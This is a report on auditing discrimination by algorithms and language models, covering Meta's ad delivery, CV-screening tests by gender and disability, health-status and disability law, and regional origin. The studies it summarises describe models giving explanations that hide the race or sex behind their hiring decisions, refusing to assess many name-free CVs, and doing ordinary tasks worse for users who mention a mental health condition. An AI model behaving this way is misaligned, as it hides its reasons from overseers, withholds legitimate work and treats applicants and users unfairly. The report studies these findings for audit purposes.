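The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated by gender. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta's advertising algorithm learns from what users click on and can reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. Meta acknowledged that data on gender could be part of the algorithm, and it failed to rebut the presumption of discrimination. The institute said Meta must revise the algorithm, according to a report carried by the American television station KVIA, but the institute's rulings are not legally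 binding.

France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. According to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025), the watchdog found that the system treated users differently because of their gender, and called this indirect discrimination. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reports that the watchdog gave Meta three months to say what it would do. Meta disagreed with the decision and said it was considering its options.

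Classifying the discrimination as indirect lets Meta try to justify it. If the algorithm withheld a job advertisement from a woman based on her recorded gender, her case would look more like direct discrimination. But outsiders could see only who received the advertisements, not how the algorithm selected those people.

Meta argued that its algorithm finds interested people, and compared this to advertising sports equipment in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. The comparison is weak for jobs because anyone can buy the sports magazine, but a woman who would like to be a mechanic cannot choose to see an advertisement that Facebook never shows her. If the algorithm relies on what other women click on, it also treats her according to her sex, like the manager who assumed that women could not lift boxes.

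Researchers at the University of Southern California advertised pairs of jobs on Facebook that required roughly the same skills (The Intercept, 2021). One employer in each pair had a mostly male workforce and the other a disproportionately female one. Facebook showed the first employer's advertisements to more men and the second's to more women, so differences in qualifications could not explain the pattern. Differences in interest might explain it if women prefer employers with more women, but then the algorithm would help to keep each workforce as it is.

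Google produced smaller gaps in an earlier European test. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* found that Google's most male and most female audiences never differed by more than 20 percentage points. In Germany, the advertisement Google showed most to women was for truck drivers. But the two platforms handled bids differently, so AlgorithmWatch could not compare them directly.

### CV tests of language models

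Facebook's algorithm reproduced the existing division of jobs between men and women, but tests of language models that read CVs have often found a preference for women.

Gao and colleagues, who found no recent model with a significant preference for white names, also tested 13 models on 48,048 pairs of male and female names. Karvonen and Marks put men's and women's names on real CVs for information technology jobs. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) converted 60 real CVs to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements from India and made each model choose between an equally qualified man and woman.

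| Study | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to each candidate | GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points; ten of 12 later models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap |
| Karvonen and Marks | Say yes or no to each candidate | Little or no gap in simple tests; a preference for women in realistic ones |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Score each candidate from 1 to 10 | Women scored 0.162 points higher on average |
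| Gerszberg and colleagues | Say whether to hire, rate qualifications and suggest pay | Women were 14.46% more likely to be hired, but most models suggested lower pay for them |
| *Who Gets the Callback?* | Choose the man or the woman | Models chose the woman between 1.4% and 87.3% of the time |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, favoured men in Gao and colleagues' test, while the newest OpenAI model they tested, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected an earlier bias when they later trained models to follow human preferences. This would explain why models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women. But none of these studies compared the same model before and after that training, so this remains a hypothesis. It also fits Gerszberg and colleagues'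 results less well, because their models were about as old as GPT-3.5 and already favoured women in hiring.

The same model can give different results depending on the form of the question. Suppose a model rates a woman at 7.1 and an otherwise identical man at 7.0. If it must choose one of them, it picks the woman every time. If it accepts everyone who scores at least 7, it accepts both and shows no gap. If the pass mark is 7.05, it accepts only the woman. The figures from India may exaggerate small preferences because the models had to choose.

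Gerszberg and colleagues tested for bias in pay with prompts that assumed the employer already wanted to hire the candidate. In the worst case, the model Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, though the gap across all industries was under three cents. An auditor who checked only the hiring decisions would have reported a bias in favour of women and missed the lower pay.

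The context in a prompt can also affect bias. In Karvonen and Marks' simple tests, instructions not to discriminate kept the gaps close to zero. When they added details that a real employer might supply, such as Meta's description of its company culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of applicants, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared across race and sex. The gaps by sex were generally smaller and consistently favoured women. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

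One reason may be that the realistic prompts made some models more selective. The Mistral model accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% in the realistic one. A small advantage for women changes a decision only when the candidate is close to the pass mark, and stricter screening may put more candidates close to it. The type of job could matter too. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job descriptions when it screened CVs, so a model might favour women for one job and men for another.

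Telling a model to ignore sex is not a reliable remedy. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried this in Japanese and found no meaningful reduction in the gap. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of it, but the CVs in each set differed only in the name, so they lacked the other clues to sex that a real CV can contain. Removing names also led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the CVs, apparently because of its content filter.

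Asking the model to explain its decisions does not help much either. Karvonen and Marks found 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name suggested a different race or sex, and none of its explanations mentioned either characteristic. In one case it accepted a Black woman, citing 20 years of experience that outweighed a poorly presented CV, and rejected a white man with the same CV, citing the format among its reasons.

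They had more success by changing the models' internal calculations. They measured the average difference between a model's internal responses to texts about men and women, and then moved its internal response to each CV to the midpoint between the two. They did the same for race. The remaining gaps were usually below one percentage point and always below 2.5. This method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer renting a commercial model does not have.

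A preference for women carries the same legal risk as a preference for men. In *Ames* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that members of a majority group do not face a higher standard of proof under Title VII. The gap between men's and women's results can appear or change size with the model, the prompt and the pass mark, so an employer has to test the combination it uses and retest when any of them changes.

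## Health status

Belgium, France and China forbid discrimination by health status, a ground that can cover anything from a slipped disc to HIV. Most other countries' laws name only disability, which usually means a lasting condition that limits what a person can do. An employer that rejects an applicant because he spent three weeks in hospital might break the law in Belgium but not in Germany. An auditor who tests for "health" discrimination has to decide which ground the test covers.

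### How the EU separated disability from sickness

The EU's employment directive forbids discrimination because of disability but does not define disability, so the Court of Justice has had to. *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-13/05* (2006), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Communities, describes *Chacón Navas*, in which a catering company dismissed an employee about seven months after a doctor certified her unfit for work. The court held that sickness is different from disability, and that a disability must be likely to last for a long time. The directive does not protect someone whose employer dismisses her solely because she is sick.

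*HK Danmark* (2013) brought many long illnesses within the definition of disability. Two Danish women had lost their jobs at a month's notice, under a law that allowed this after 120 days of paid sick leave in a year. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Joined Cases C-335/11 and C-337/11* (2013), an illness can count as a disability, whether or not it is curable, if it causes a long-term limitation that, together with barriers around the person, may stop them from working on an equal basis with others. The person does not have to be completely unable to work.

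The court also found that the 120-day rule was likely to put disabled workers at a disadvantage, because they can fall ill from their disability as well as from common illnesses such as flu. It left the Danish court to decide whether the rule was justified. A CV screener that deducts points for long absences works in much the same way, so its use could lead to the same kind of indirect discrimination claim.

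The court next considered obesity in the case of Karsten Kaltoft, a severely obese childminder who lost his job with a Danish municipality after 15 years. Benedi Lahuerta explains in *Case C-354/13 Kaltoft v Municipality of Billund* that the court refused in 2014 to treat obesity as a ground of its own. It held that obesity can be a disability if it hinders someone's work over the long term, for example by making it hard to move around. The open list in the EU's Charter did not help Kaltoft, because the Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law.

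Under *Kaltoft*, only one of two childminders of the same weight may be legally disabled, because disability depends on how obesity affects each of them at work. An auditor therefore cannot identify the protected group from diagnoses or body mass index.

The court has since extended protection to some people who are not disabled themselves. According to the law firm Plesner, it ruled in *Bervidi* (2025) that employees associated with a disabled person may claim indirect discrimination, and that their employers may have to accommodate them. A father with a two-year gap in his CV from caring for his disabled son might have such a claim, but an audit would count him as not disabled.

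Britain's Equality Act defines disability by its effect on normal day-to-day activities. Morgan Lewis (2013), a law firm, noted after *HK Danmark* that tribunals generally did not count specialist work duties among these activities. A violinist with a slight tremor who could still cook and drive might have fallen outside the Act. HSF Kramer (2013), another law firm, thought this approach might have to change to match the EU's focus on professional life. Since January 2024, the Act has also taken into account a person's ability to take part in working life.

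### Four applicants

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers people who have an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, people who have a record of one, and people whom an employer regards as having an impairment. People in the last group do not have to show that the supposed impairment would limit them, but the Act excludes conditions that are both minor and expected to last six months or less. It gives this group no right to accommodation.

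The table applies four laws to four applicants. The woman with depression has told nobody about it, not even a doctor.

| Applicant | Belgium (health status) | EU directive (disability) | Britain (disability) | United States (disability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has diabetes, controlled with medicine | Yes | Depends on its effect at work | Usually, because the Act ignores the benefit of treatment | Almost always, for the same reason |
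| Had cancer ten years ago | Yes | Unclear if there are no lasting effects | Yes | Yes, through the record of it |
| Has depression, has told nobody | Yes | If long-term and limiting | If long-term and limiting | If substantially limiting |
| Wrongly thought to be ill | Yes | Unclear | If the supposed illness would be a disability | Unless the supposed illness is minor and short |

Belgium's law gives such simple answers partly because legislators have amended it. It used to cover "current or future" health, which left out people who had recovered from an illness such as cancer. Legislators removed the words "current or future" in 2022, and a year later they added protection for people who are assumed to have a protected characteristic.

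The woman with depression may meet every definition and still struggle to bring a direct discrimination claim, because an employer that doesn't know about her illness can hardly reject her for it. But if her depression left a 14-month gap in her CV, screening software could mark her down for the gap without anyone at the company learning the reason for it. She might then have a claim for indirect discrimination, which does not depend on what the employer knew.

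American law also protects some people who have never been ill. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars employers and health insurers from using genetic test results or family medical history. A company could not lawfully reject a healthy woman because her father had Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. The Act does not stop a life insurer from charging her more.

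### Why one column is not enough

Many audits would record disability in a single column marked "disabled" or "not disabled". *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) argues that fairness methods usually assume neat categories, even though disability is especially diverse. It quotes the researcher Shari Trewin, who argues that balanced training data is harder to gather for disability than for sex, race or age because disability has so many forms and degrees.

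Combining different disabilities into one group can conceal discrimination. If a screener selects 30% of 800 applicants without a disability, 40 of 100 deaf applicants and 20 of 100 applicants with depression, the selection rate for the two disabled groups together is also 30%, so their impact ratio is 1.0. The ratio for applicants with depression alone is 0.67.

*AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) describes testing every possible sub-group as impractical, because the data will rarely include enough people or enough detail to test each condition separately. A person can also have more than one condition. A deaf man with depression, for example, belongs to two groups.

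Health also changes over time. Someone with multiple sclerosis may work normally for two years, have a relapse and recover. If the auditor records her health in March and the screener rejects her in September, the record may be out of date. Sex and regional origin rarely raise this problem.

### Ways to measure health

An auditor could ask applicants whether they are disabled, but their answers may depend on how the question is worded. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) reproduces a definition from job listings at Meta, Google and Amazon. It covers anyone who has, or has ever had, a condition that substantially limits a major life activity, and its examples include diabetes, depression and past cancer. The first three applicants in the table could therefore all answer yes under this definition, but they might all answer no if a form simply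 asked "Are you disabled?"

Doctors and insurers record illnesses as standard diagnosis codes, which identify the disease precisely but give little information about how it affects someone's work. These records also omit people who have not seen a doctor. Benefit records cover an even narrower group. The main American disability benefit is for people who cannot do substantial work, so few of its recipients will be in a pool of job applicants.

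Functional questions avoid both diagnoses and the word "disabled". The best-known questions come from the Washington Group, a body of statisticians set up under the United Nations. Its short set covers how much difficulty a person has seeing, hearing, walking, remembering or concentrating, washing or dressing, and communicating. Anyone who answers "a lot of difficulty" or "cannot do at all" to at least one question counts as disabled.

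| Applicant | Job-listing definition | Diagnosis codes | Benefit records | Washington Group short set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled diabetes | Found, if he answers | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Cancer ten years ago | Found, if he answers | Found, if the records go back far enough | Missed | Missed, unless effects remain |
| Depression, told nobody | Found, if she answers | Missed | Missed | Found only if it causes a lot of difficulty |
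| Wrongly thought to be ill | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A question that follows the legal definition is usually best for auditing hiring decisions, because it is meant to identify the people who could bring a claim. Functional questions are better for finding out whether people can use an online assessment, because a blind applicant needs the assessment to work with her screen reader, whatever disease caused her blindness. The Washington Group also has a longer set of questions that covers anxiety and depression.

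Measures of health status cannot identify people whom an employer wrongly believes to be ill, because they are healthy. A paired test could help detect discrimination against them, for example by comparing how an AI system scores two CVs that are identical except that one includes "volunteer, cancer survivors' group".

Linking applicants to medical or benefit records would avoid the problem of people not answering, but would seriously intrude on their privacy. The European Disability Forum's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* objects that the EU's new exception for bias testing lets organisations use such sensitive data without people's consent and largely decide for themselves when they need it.

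### Proxies for health

A system can pick up signs of illness even when people aren't asked about their health. Regular purchases of insulin almost certainly mean someone in the household has diabetes, though not necessarily the buyer. Insurance claims can reveal a diagnosis directly, or indirectly through a series of visits to the same kind of clinic. Employment gaps are much weaker evidence, since people also stop work to raise children, study or look for another job.

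How a person uses a computer or speaks can also be a sign of their health. Parkinson's disease can slow someone's typing, and depression can make speech slower and flatter. Software that scores video interviews might score a stammer as a lack of confidence. In a timed game, dyslexia, a weak hand, a screen reader or an old laptop could each cause a slow response, and the recorded time doesn't show which one did.

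Some of these signals may also measure ability. An air traffic controller has to react quickly, so response times are relevant to that job, but they are much less relevant to writing contracts.

Under British law, an employer discriminates if it treats someone unfavourably because of something that results from a disability, such as sick leave, unless it can justify the treatment or could not reasonably have known of the disability. The claimant does not have to show that anyone else was or would have been treated better. An applicant who explained on the form that her employment gap was due to cancer treatment could use this rule if a screener rejected her for the gap. An applicant who told nobody about her depression probably could not, because the employer could not reasonably have known of it.

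### Tests of language models in hiring

The largest recent test found a fairly small average penalty for disability. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, gave 29 language models pairs of invented CVs for 177 American occupations and asked which candidate to hire. Each model made 70,800 choices. Every CV stated the candidate's gender and race, and whether the candidate reported a disability.

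On average, models trained in the usual way to follow instructions and human preferences chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical non-disabled candidates. Between two such candidates, the disabled one would be chosen about 48 times in 100. The same models favoured women by 13% and Black candidates by 8%. Almost all of them favoured women and Black candidates, but some favoured disabled candidates and others non-disabled ones, so the average for disability is a poor guide to the model that a particular employer uses.

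Human employers seem to be more biased against disabled applicants than the models are. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 169 experiments in which disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses than others. The comparison is rough, because in those experiments researchers sent applications to real employers in several countries, while the models had to pick one of two candidates. A separate American experiment found a smaller gap of 26%.

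The researchers also compared ten of the models with their earlier versions, which had been trained only to predict text. The later training made the disability penalty about two and a half times as large. One possible reason is that the training material contains less in favour of disabled people. In the safety data for Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully open training data, passages supporting equality for disabled people were 34% less common than those supporting gender equality. This fits the results, but nobody has yet tested whether adding more such passages and retraining the model would shrink the penalty.

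The CVs mentioned only "a disability" without naming a condition, but an older experiment suggests that the condition matters. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rank a student's CV against the same CV with four disability-related items added, including a leadership award and a scholarship. The longer CV was stronger, so it should have ranked first every time.

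| Disability in the extra items | Times ranked first, out of 10 | With instructions on disability |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Unspecified disability | 5 | 10 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |

For the last column, the researchers told the model to avoid prejudice against disabled people and gave it some principles of disability justice. This helped greatly with deafness but not at all with depression. Ten trials per condition are too few to rank the conditions reliably, and GPT-4 preferred one of two identical CVs in three of ten trials. Still, reporting only the overall score of 15 out of 60 would have hidden the contrast between blindness and autism.

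Declining to answer a question about disability does not necessarily protect applicants from bias. Kamruzzaman and Kim asked five small models to choose among three candidates who differed only in their answers to such a question: yes, no, or "I do not want to answer". All five models most often chose the candidate who answered no. Llama 3.2 and Mistral preferred the candidate who declined to answer over the one who said yes, but GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. One of Mistral's explanations was that a man without a disability had "built a career without needing accommodations".

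The models had to choose one of three identical candidates, so these results may exaggerate a slight preference. They are still a good reason to keep the answers to monitoring questions away from the screener.

### Tests of what models write

To examine what models say about disabled people, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, had six models write 2,820 conversations in which two managers discuss a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. At least one of eight harms, such as doubting the candidate's competence or valuing them mainly as a symbol of diversity, appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about candidates with no stated identity. Four widely used filters for toxic language detected almost none of these harms.

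The stereotypes varied with the condition. The managers in these conversations wondered how a blind developer would use his tools but credited autistic candidates with exceptional focus. Such praise might help an autistic programmer get an interview but hurt an autistic applicant for a job that involves meeting clients.

The 99.7% figure overstates the problem for a legal test. Phutane and colleagues count a conversation as harmful if it presents assistive technology as a way to overcome a disability, or offers help the candidate has not asked for. Some of these remarks are patronising, but an employer that may have to provide a screen reader is entitled to discuss screen readers. The study also measured what the managers said, not whether disabled candidates got fewer jobs.

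Models may also serve disabled users badly. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested three models on 175 prompts, and people with experience of disability judged the answers. One model told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was cooked. The share of harmful answers was 37.3% for prompts about vision, 30.0% for hearing and speech, and 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning. Results for blindness were relatively good in the CV experiment but the worst here, so an auditor should not assume that good results for a condition in one task will carry over to another.

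Part of the difference may come from the prompts, which varied by condition. The judges also disagreed about 27% of the answers, especially about whether an answer expressed pity. Kim and colleagues found that each judge gave the highest ratings to harms close to their own experience. A panel with no deaf member might therefore miss problems that a deaf user would notice at once.

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) used automated scores instead of human judges. It compared 21 models' answers to ordinary questions with their answers to versions of the same questions that mentioned one of nine types of disability. It found the largest problems for hearing, speech and mobility disabilities. Some errors were obvious, such as recommending text-to-speech software to people who cannot hear.

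Their headline percentages are less convincing. In 49% of pairs, GPT-4o's answer to the question that mentioned a disability scored at least 5% lower on overall quality than its answer to the question that didn't. This percentage doesn't reflect how often the disability answer scored higher, so random variation could account for much of it. "How can parents support children with vision impairments in their education?" is also harder to answer than the same question without the impairment. The researchers did find a significant average drop for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, when the question mentioned a visual impairment.

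A cleaner design changes only what users say about themselves. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave AI agents harmless tasks, sometimes with a short description of the user's job and hobbies, and sometimes with that description plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

| Model | No description | Job and hobbies | With the extra sentence |
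|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |

The percentages measure how well the agents completed the tasks. Without the middle column, an auditor would attribute all of GPT-5.2's 10.4-point drop to the mention of mental health, when 6.6 of those points came from adding any description at all. The remaining effects are modest, and Yildirim warns that they were not always statistically reliable across the experiment. If they are real, the woman with depression would get slightly worse help with ordinary tasks after telling an agent about her depression.

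### Equal rates and individual adjustments

British, American and EU employment law require employers to make reasonable adjustments (called accommodations in American law) for disabled people, such as extra time in a test or, after *HK Danmark*, shorter working hours. An employer can refuse an adjustment only if it would be too great a burden. Because the employer owes this duty to the individual, even a perfect impact ratio would not show that it had treated disabled applicants lawfully.

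An employer might use an online assessment that does not work with screen readers. Of 200 disabled applicants, ten are blind and cannot finish it. The employer selects 60 of the other 190, so 30% of disabled applicants succeed, the same rate as for everyone else. All ten blind applicants may still have a good claim, and the employer cannot use the success of the other 60 as a defence.

A paired test has the opposite weakness, because it counts any difference in how two otherwise identical applicants are treated as a fault. The law may require an employer to give a dyslexic applicant 25% more time on an assessment than an applicant who is not dyslexic, and giving both 20 minutes could be unlawful.

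Software can also make it harder to ask for an adjustment. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) points out that applicants may not notice when an opaque hiring system puts them at a disadvantage, and that employers have little incentive to examine its recommendations. Someone whose slow typing has lowered her score will not ask for more time if nobody has told her that the system measures typing speed.

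An audit of adjustments has to cover the process as well as the results. The auditor could try the assessment with a screen reader, check that it tells applicants what it measures, and request extra time to see whether anyone replies. The auditor could then compare the scores of people who received an adjustment with everyone else's. Glazko and colleagues describe a 2023 study that made this comparison for a hiring assessment taken by 400,000 people, with adjustments for colour blindness, dyslexia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The study found that the developer's methods for preventing bias worked for those who used the adjustments, but its design meant it could show little about people who needed an adjustment and did not ask for one.

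### When a system may use health

Some decisions ought to depend on health. A hospital should treat a patient with heart failure differently from a healthy patient, and a bus company may reject a driver who cannot see well enough to drive. In *Chacón Navas*, the court accepted that an employer may dismiss a disabled worker who cannot perform the essential functions of the job, but only after considering the duty to accommodate her.

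Insurance law varies more. American health insurers generally may not charge people more because they are ill, but life insurers may. British insurers may treat disabled people differently if they rely on relevant information from a reasonable source. In France, an insurer that covers a mortgage may not ask about cancer if treatment ended at least five years ago and there has been no relapse. This rule would normally protect the man who had cancer ten years ago, even if his medical history still helped to predict his risk of dying.

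When a system is allowed to use health status, an auditor should compare its results for people with the same medical needs or the same risk, rather than for sick and healthy people, whose results should differ. An algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs failed a test of this kind.

*Artificial Intolerance* (2026) applies the idea to language models that recommend treatment. Adding a single stigmatising sentence to a patient's notes was enough to change the models' decisions significantly. Remarks that cast doubt on a patient's symptoms reduced the quality of treatment most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain and has no objective test, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Two patients with the same diagnosis code could therefore receive different care if one patient's doctor had recorded doubts about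 their symptoms.

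## Regional origin

Regional origin is the part of a country a person comes from. Two applicants can share a nationality and an ethnicity and live on the same street but differ in regional origin, and an employer may prefer one of them for that reason. To test for this bias, an auditor has to decide what "comes from" means. The answer is obvious for someone who has never moved, but less clear for the many people who have moved or whose parents did.

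### One applicant, three places

Chen Mei is an invented job applicant. Her parents grew up in Henan, a populous inland province of China, and moved to Shanghai for work before she was born. China's household registration system (*hukou*) ties every citizen to one place and affects which schools and public services they can use. Children normally take a parent's registration, so Mei's is in Henan, though she has never lived there. After university she moved to Hangzhou, a city near Shanghai.

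| Measure | Where Mei comes from |
|---|---|
| Birthplace | Shanghai |
| Where she grew up | Shanghai |
| Household registration | Henan |
| Ancestral home | Henan |
| Current address | Hangzhou |

Her current address is the easiest of these to obtain but the worst guide to her origin, because it changes whenever she moves. The other measures are relevant to different kinds of discrimination. An employer who thinks people from Henan are dishonest will probably go by the registration on her application form, while a landlord who only hears her on the telephone will go by the accent she acquired in Shanghai. Even "where she grew up" can mean two places, because many migrants' children return to their registered province for the last years of school to take the university entrance exam there.

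The choice can decide the result of an audit. Suppose a Shanghai company's screener selects 30% of applicants with a Shanghai registration and 20% of everyone else, wherever they were born:

| Birthplace | Registration | Applicants | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Shanghai | 400 | 120 |
| Shanghai | Elsewhere | 200 | 40 |
| Elsewhere | Shanghai | 200 | 60 |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | 200 | 40 |

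An auditor who groups applicants by registration finds an impact ratio of 0.67. If the auditor groups the same people by birthplace instead, the selection rates are 26.7% and 25%, which gives a ratio of 0.94, and the screener passes.

Researchers who study Chinese employers often record only whether a worker's registration is local. *Do employers prefer migrant workers?*, which uses data from a Chinese job board, finds that employers were 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points more likely to call back applicants without a local registration. This is useful evidence about migrants as a whole, but the local/non-local distinction groups people from Henan with people from rich coastal provinces. An employer could therefore favour migrants in general and still turn away everyone from Henan.

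### South Korea's definition

Under South Korea's *National Human Rights Commission of Korea Act* (2020), region of origin can mean a person's birthplace, their place of registration or the area where they mainly lived before adulthood, and the definition allows other measures. The Act lists state of origin and ethnic origin separately, so a Korean who faces discrimination for being from the south-western Jeolla region does not have to argue that people from Jeolla are an ethnic group. A Korean in Mei's position could complain of being treated worse for coming from either of her first two places, but her current address would not count by itself.

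The place of registration in this definition comes from the family register. Under the *Act on Registration of Family Relations*, the register also records a "place of family origin", the historic seat of a person's clan. Millions of Koreans called Kim belong to a clan named after the city of Gimhae, and most have no other connection with the city. An auditor who confused the two entries would put many people in the wrong region. Lei and Chang (2022) explain in *什麼是就業歧視？* ("What is employment discrimination?") that Taiwan's employment law does protect ancestral home, and lists it separately from birthplace and language.

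South Korea also bars employers from collecting an applicant's region of origin unless the job requires it, according to Baker McKenzie's *Data Processing in the Employment Context* (2025). Mercer's *South Korea Restricts Private-Sector Hiring Based on Bribes, Personal Bias* adds that the rule covers private companies with at least 30 employees, and that they may still ask for an applicant's current residence and school. The school can reveal the applicant's region of origin.

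Another gap in the rule concerns questions asked aloud. Asia Business Daily reports that a rejected applicant complained to the labour ministry about interview questions. The ministry's Seoul office replied that an employer has not collected the information if it only asks aloud and does not write the answer in its recruitment documents.

This rule protects applicants from prejudiced recruiters but obstructs outcome audits. A company that wanted to compare selection rates for people from Jeolla and from Gyeongsang, in the south-east, would need data it is not allowed to collect, because checking software for bias is unlikely to count as a requirement of the job. A paired test avoids this problem because it uses invented applicants.

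### The applicant from Henan

China's main statute on equal access to jobs names only ethnicity, race, sex and religion, followed by a word meaning "and so on". A court had to decide whether region was among the unnamed grounds when a 23-year-old woman called Yan sued a resort company in Zhejiang province, on China's east coast. In July 2019 she had applied to be a legal specialist and an assistant to the chairman. On both rejection notices, the company gave the reason as "Henanese", according to Sixth Tone's *Hating on Henan?*

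The company said that she lacked experience and that someone had typed her home province in the wrong box. An employee told reporters that three of the company's seven staff came from Henan. The Hangzhou Internet Court found no adequate evidence of a typing error. In November 2019 it ordered a public apology and awarded her 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 60,000 yuan she had asked for.

The three colleagues from Henan would have made the company look fair in a workforce audit, but they did not help it in court because Yan's claim was about how the company had treated her. L&E Global's *Hangzhou Court held that the employer infringed upon the employee’s equal employment* (2019) reports that the court called region a "born factor" that no one can choose.

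The Supreme People's Court designated the ruling Guiding Case 185 in 2022, so lower courts should refer to it in similar cases. A passage translated in CBL Translations' *China’s emerging law against age discrimination* distinguishes qualifications that people earn, such as education and experience, from traits unrelated to the job, which include both household registration and geographic location. This is broad enough to help Mei. The resort's form asked for household registration and current city separately, so it would have shown her as registered in Henan and living in Hangzhou. If the company had rejected her as "Henanese", it could not have defended the decision by saying that she had never lived there.

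The court's reasoning fits birthplace better than household registration, because nobody can change where they were born, but some adults transfer their registration, even to cities such as Shanghai that make it difficult. Chinese lawyers have also disagreed about which ground to name. *反就业歧视法（专家建议稿）* (2016), an expert draft of a law against employment discrimination, lists household registration but not region.

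It is doubtful that this was the first such ruling in China, although Ma (2019) reports in *Resort loses discrimination suit, must pay 10,000 yuan* that it is widely believed to be. Zhou (2012) had already counted region, in *从身高到基因* ("From Height to Genes"), among 12 grounds of discrimination in cases that Chinese courts and arbitrators decided between 2000 and 2011.

### Europe and the United States

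EU equality directives do not mention region, so a claimant has to show that regional origin amounts to ethnic origin. The 2017 judgment in *Jyske Finans* shows how difficult this is. Ismar Huskic was born in what is now Bosnia and moved to Denmark in 1993. When he applied for a car loan, the lender asked him for a passport as well as his driving licence, because the licence showed that he was born outside the EU. The Court of Justice of the EU found no ethnic discrimination. Farkas, in slides for a course on EU law, quotes an opinion in the case that one can tell "surprisingly little" about a person's ethnic origin from their birthplace.

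According to *The definition of discrimination*, ethnic origin depends on a combination of factors, such as nationality, religion, language, culture and traditions. If country of birth is not enough to establish a person's ethnic origin, province of birth will rarely be enough either.

Treating people differently based on place can still be ethnic discrimination if a decision-maker uses the place as a proxy for an ethnic group. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company put meters six or seven metres up its poles in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but at about 1.7 metres in other districts. A shopkeeper in the Roma district who was not Roma herself complained, and the Court of Justice held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

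The Court of Justice of the EU (2025) considered a Danish law that reduces public family housing in certain areas. One of the law's criteria is that more than half the residents are immigrants from "non-Western countries" or their descendants. Agence Europe's *Public housing in Denmark* reports that the court said this may be ethnic discrimination, depending on the circumstances, and left the Danish court to decide.

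A Romanian lender that gave applicants from Harghita lower scores because most people there are ethnic Hungarians could therefore be breaking EU law. EU law would probably not protect applicants who received lower scores because they came from a poor county where nearly everyone is ethnically Romanian.

In 2010 the Stuttgart labour court dismissed a discrimination claim by a woman from East Berlin. She had applied for a bookkeeping job near Stuttgart and got her CV back with a minus sign and the word "Ossi", a slang term for East Germans, written on it. The court accepted that the note could be insulting, but held that East Germans are not an ethnic group because they have no separate language, religion or long common history. Germany's constitution forbids the state to disadvantage anyone because of their *Heimat*, which includes the place they come from, but the statute that binds private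 employers does not include this ground.

Britain protects "national origins", and Scottish judges have accepted that the English and the Scots have different ones. An Edinburgh employer therefore breaks the law by rejecting applicants for being from England, though it is usually legal for a London employer to reject applicants for being from Liverpool. American law also protects national origin but not regional origin alone. The EEOC's *情况介绍:民族血统歧视*, a fact sheet in Chinese on national origin, includes accents, surnames and schools that people associate with a national group. In 1980 a federal court in Louisiana accepted a claim from a Cajun, a descendant of French settlers whom the British expelled from Canada, but someone rejected merely for being from New York would have no such claim.

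France added place of residence to its list of protected grounds in 2014, mainly to help people who live in stigmatised suburbs. This ground concerns where someone lives now. In Mei's case, it would cover discrimination against residents of Hangzhou but not against people from Henan. A woman who grew up in a poor suburb of Paris and then moved to the centre would lose this protection, even if employers still rejected her because of her accent or her school. The French labour code separately forbids discrimination by "origin" but does not define the word.

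### Proxies for region

Deleting the registration column from Mei's application would leave several other clues, and they point to different places:

| Signal | What it usually reflects | What it suggests about Mei |
|---|---|---|
| Identity number | First place of registration | Henan |
| School | Where a person grew up | Shanghai |
| Accent or dialect | Where a person grew up, and their parents' speech | Probably Shanghai |
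| Mobile phone prefix | Where a person first got the number | Shanghai or Hangzhou |
| Surname | Distant ancestry, very roughly | The south-east coast |

The last row is wrong. Chen is especially common in the coastal provinces of Fujian and Guangdong, but millions of people elsewhere also have the name.

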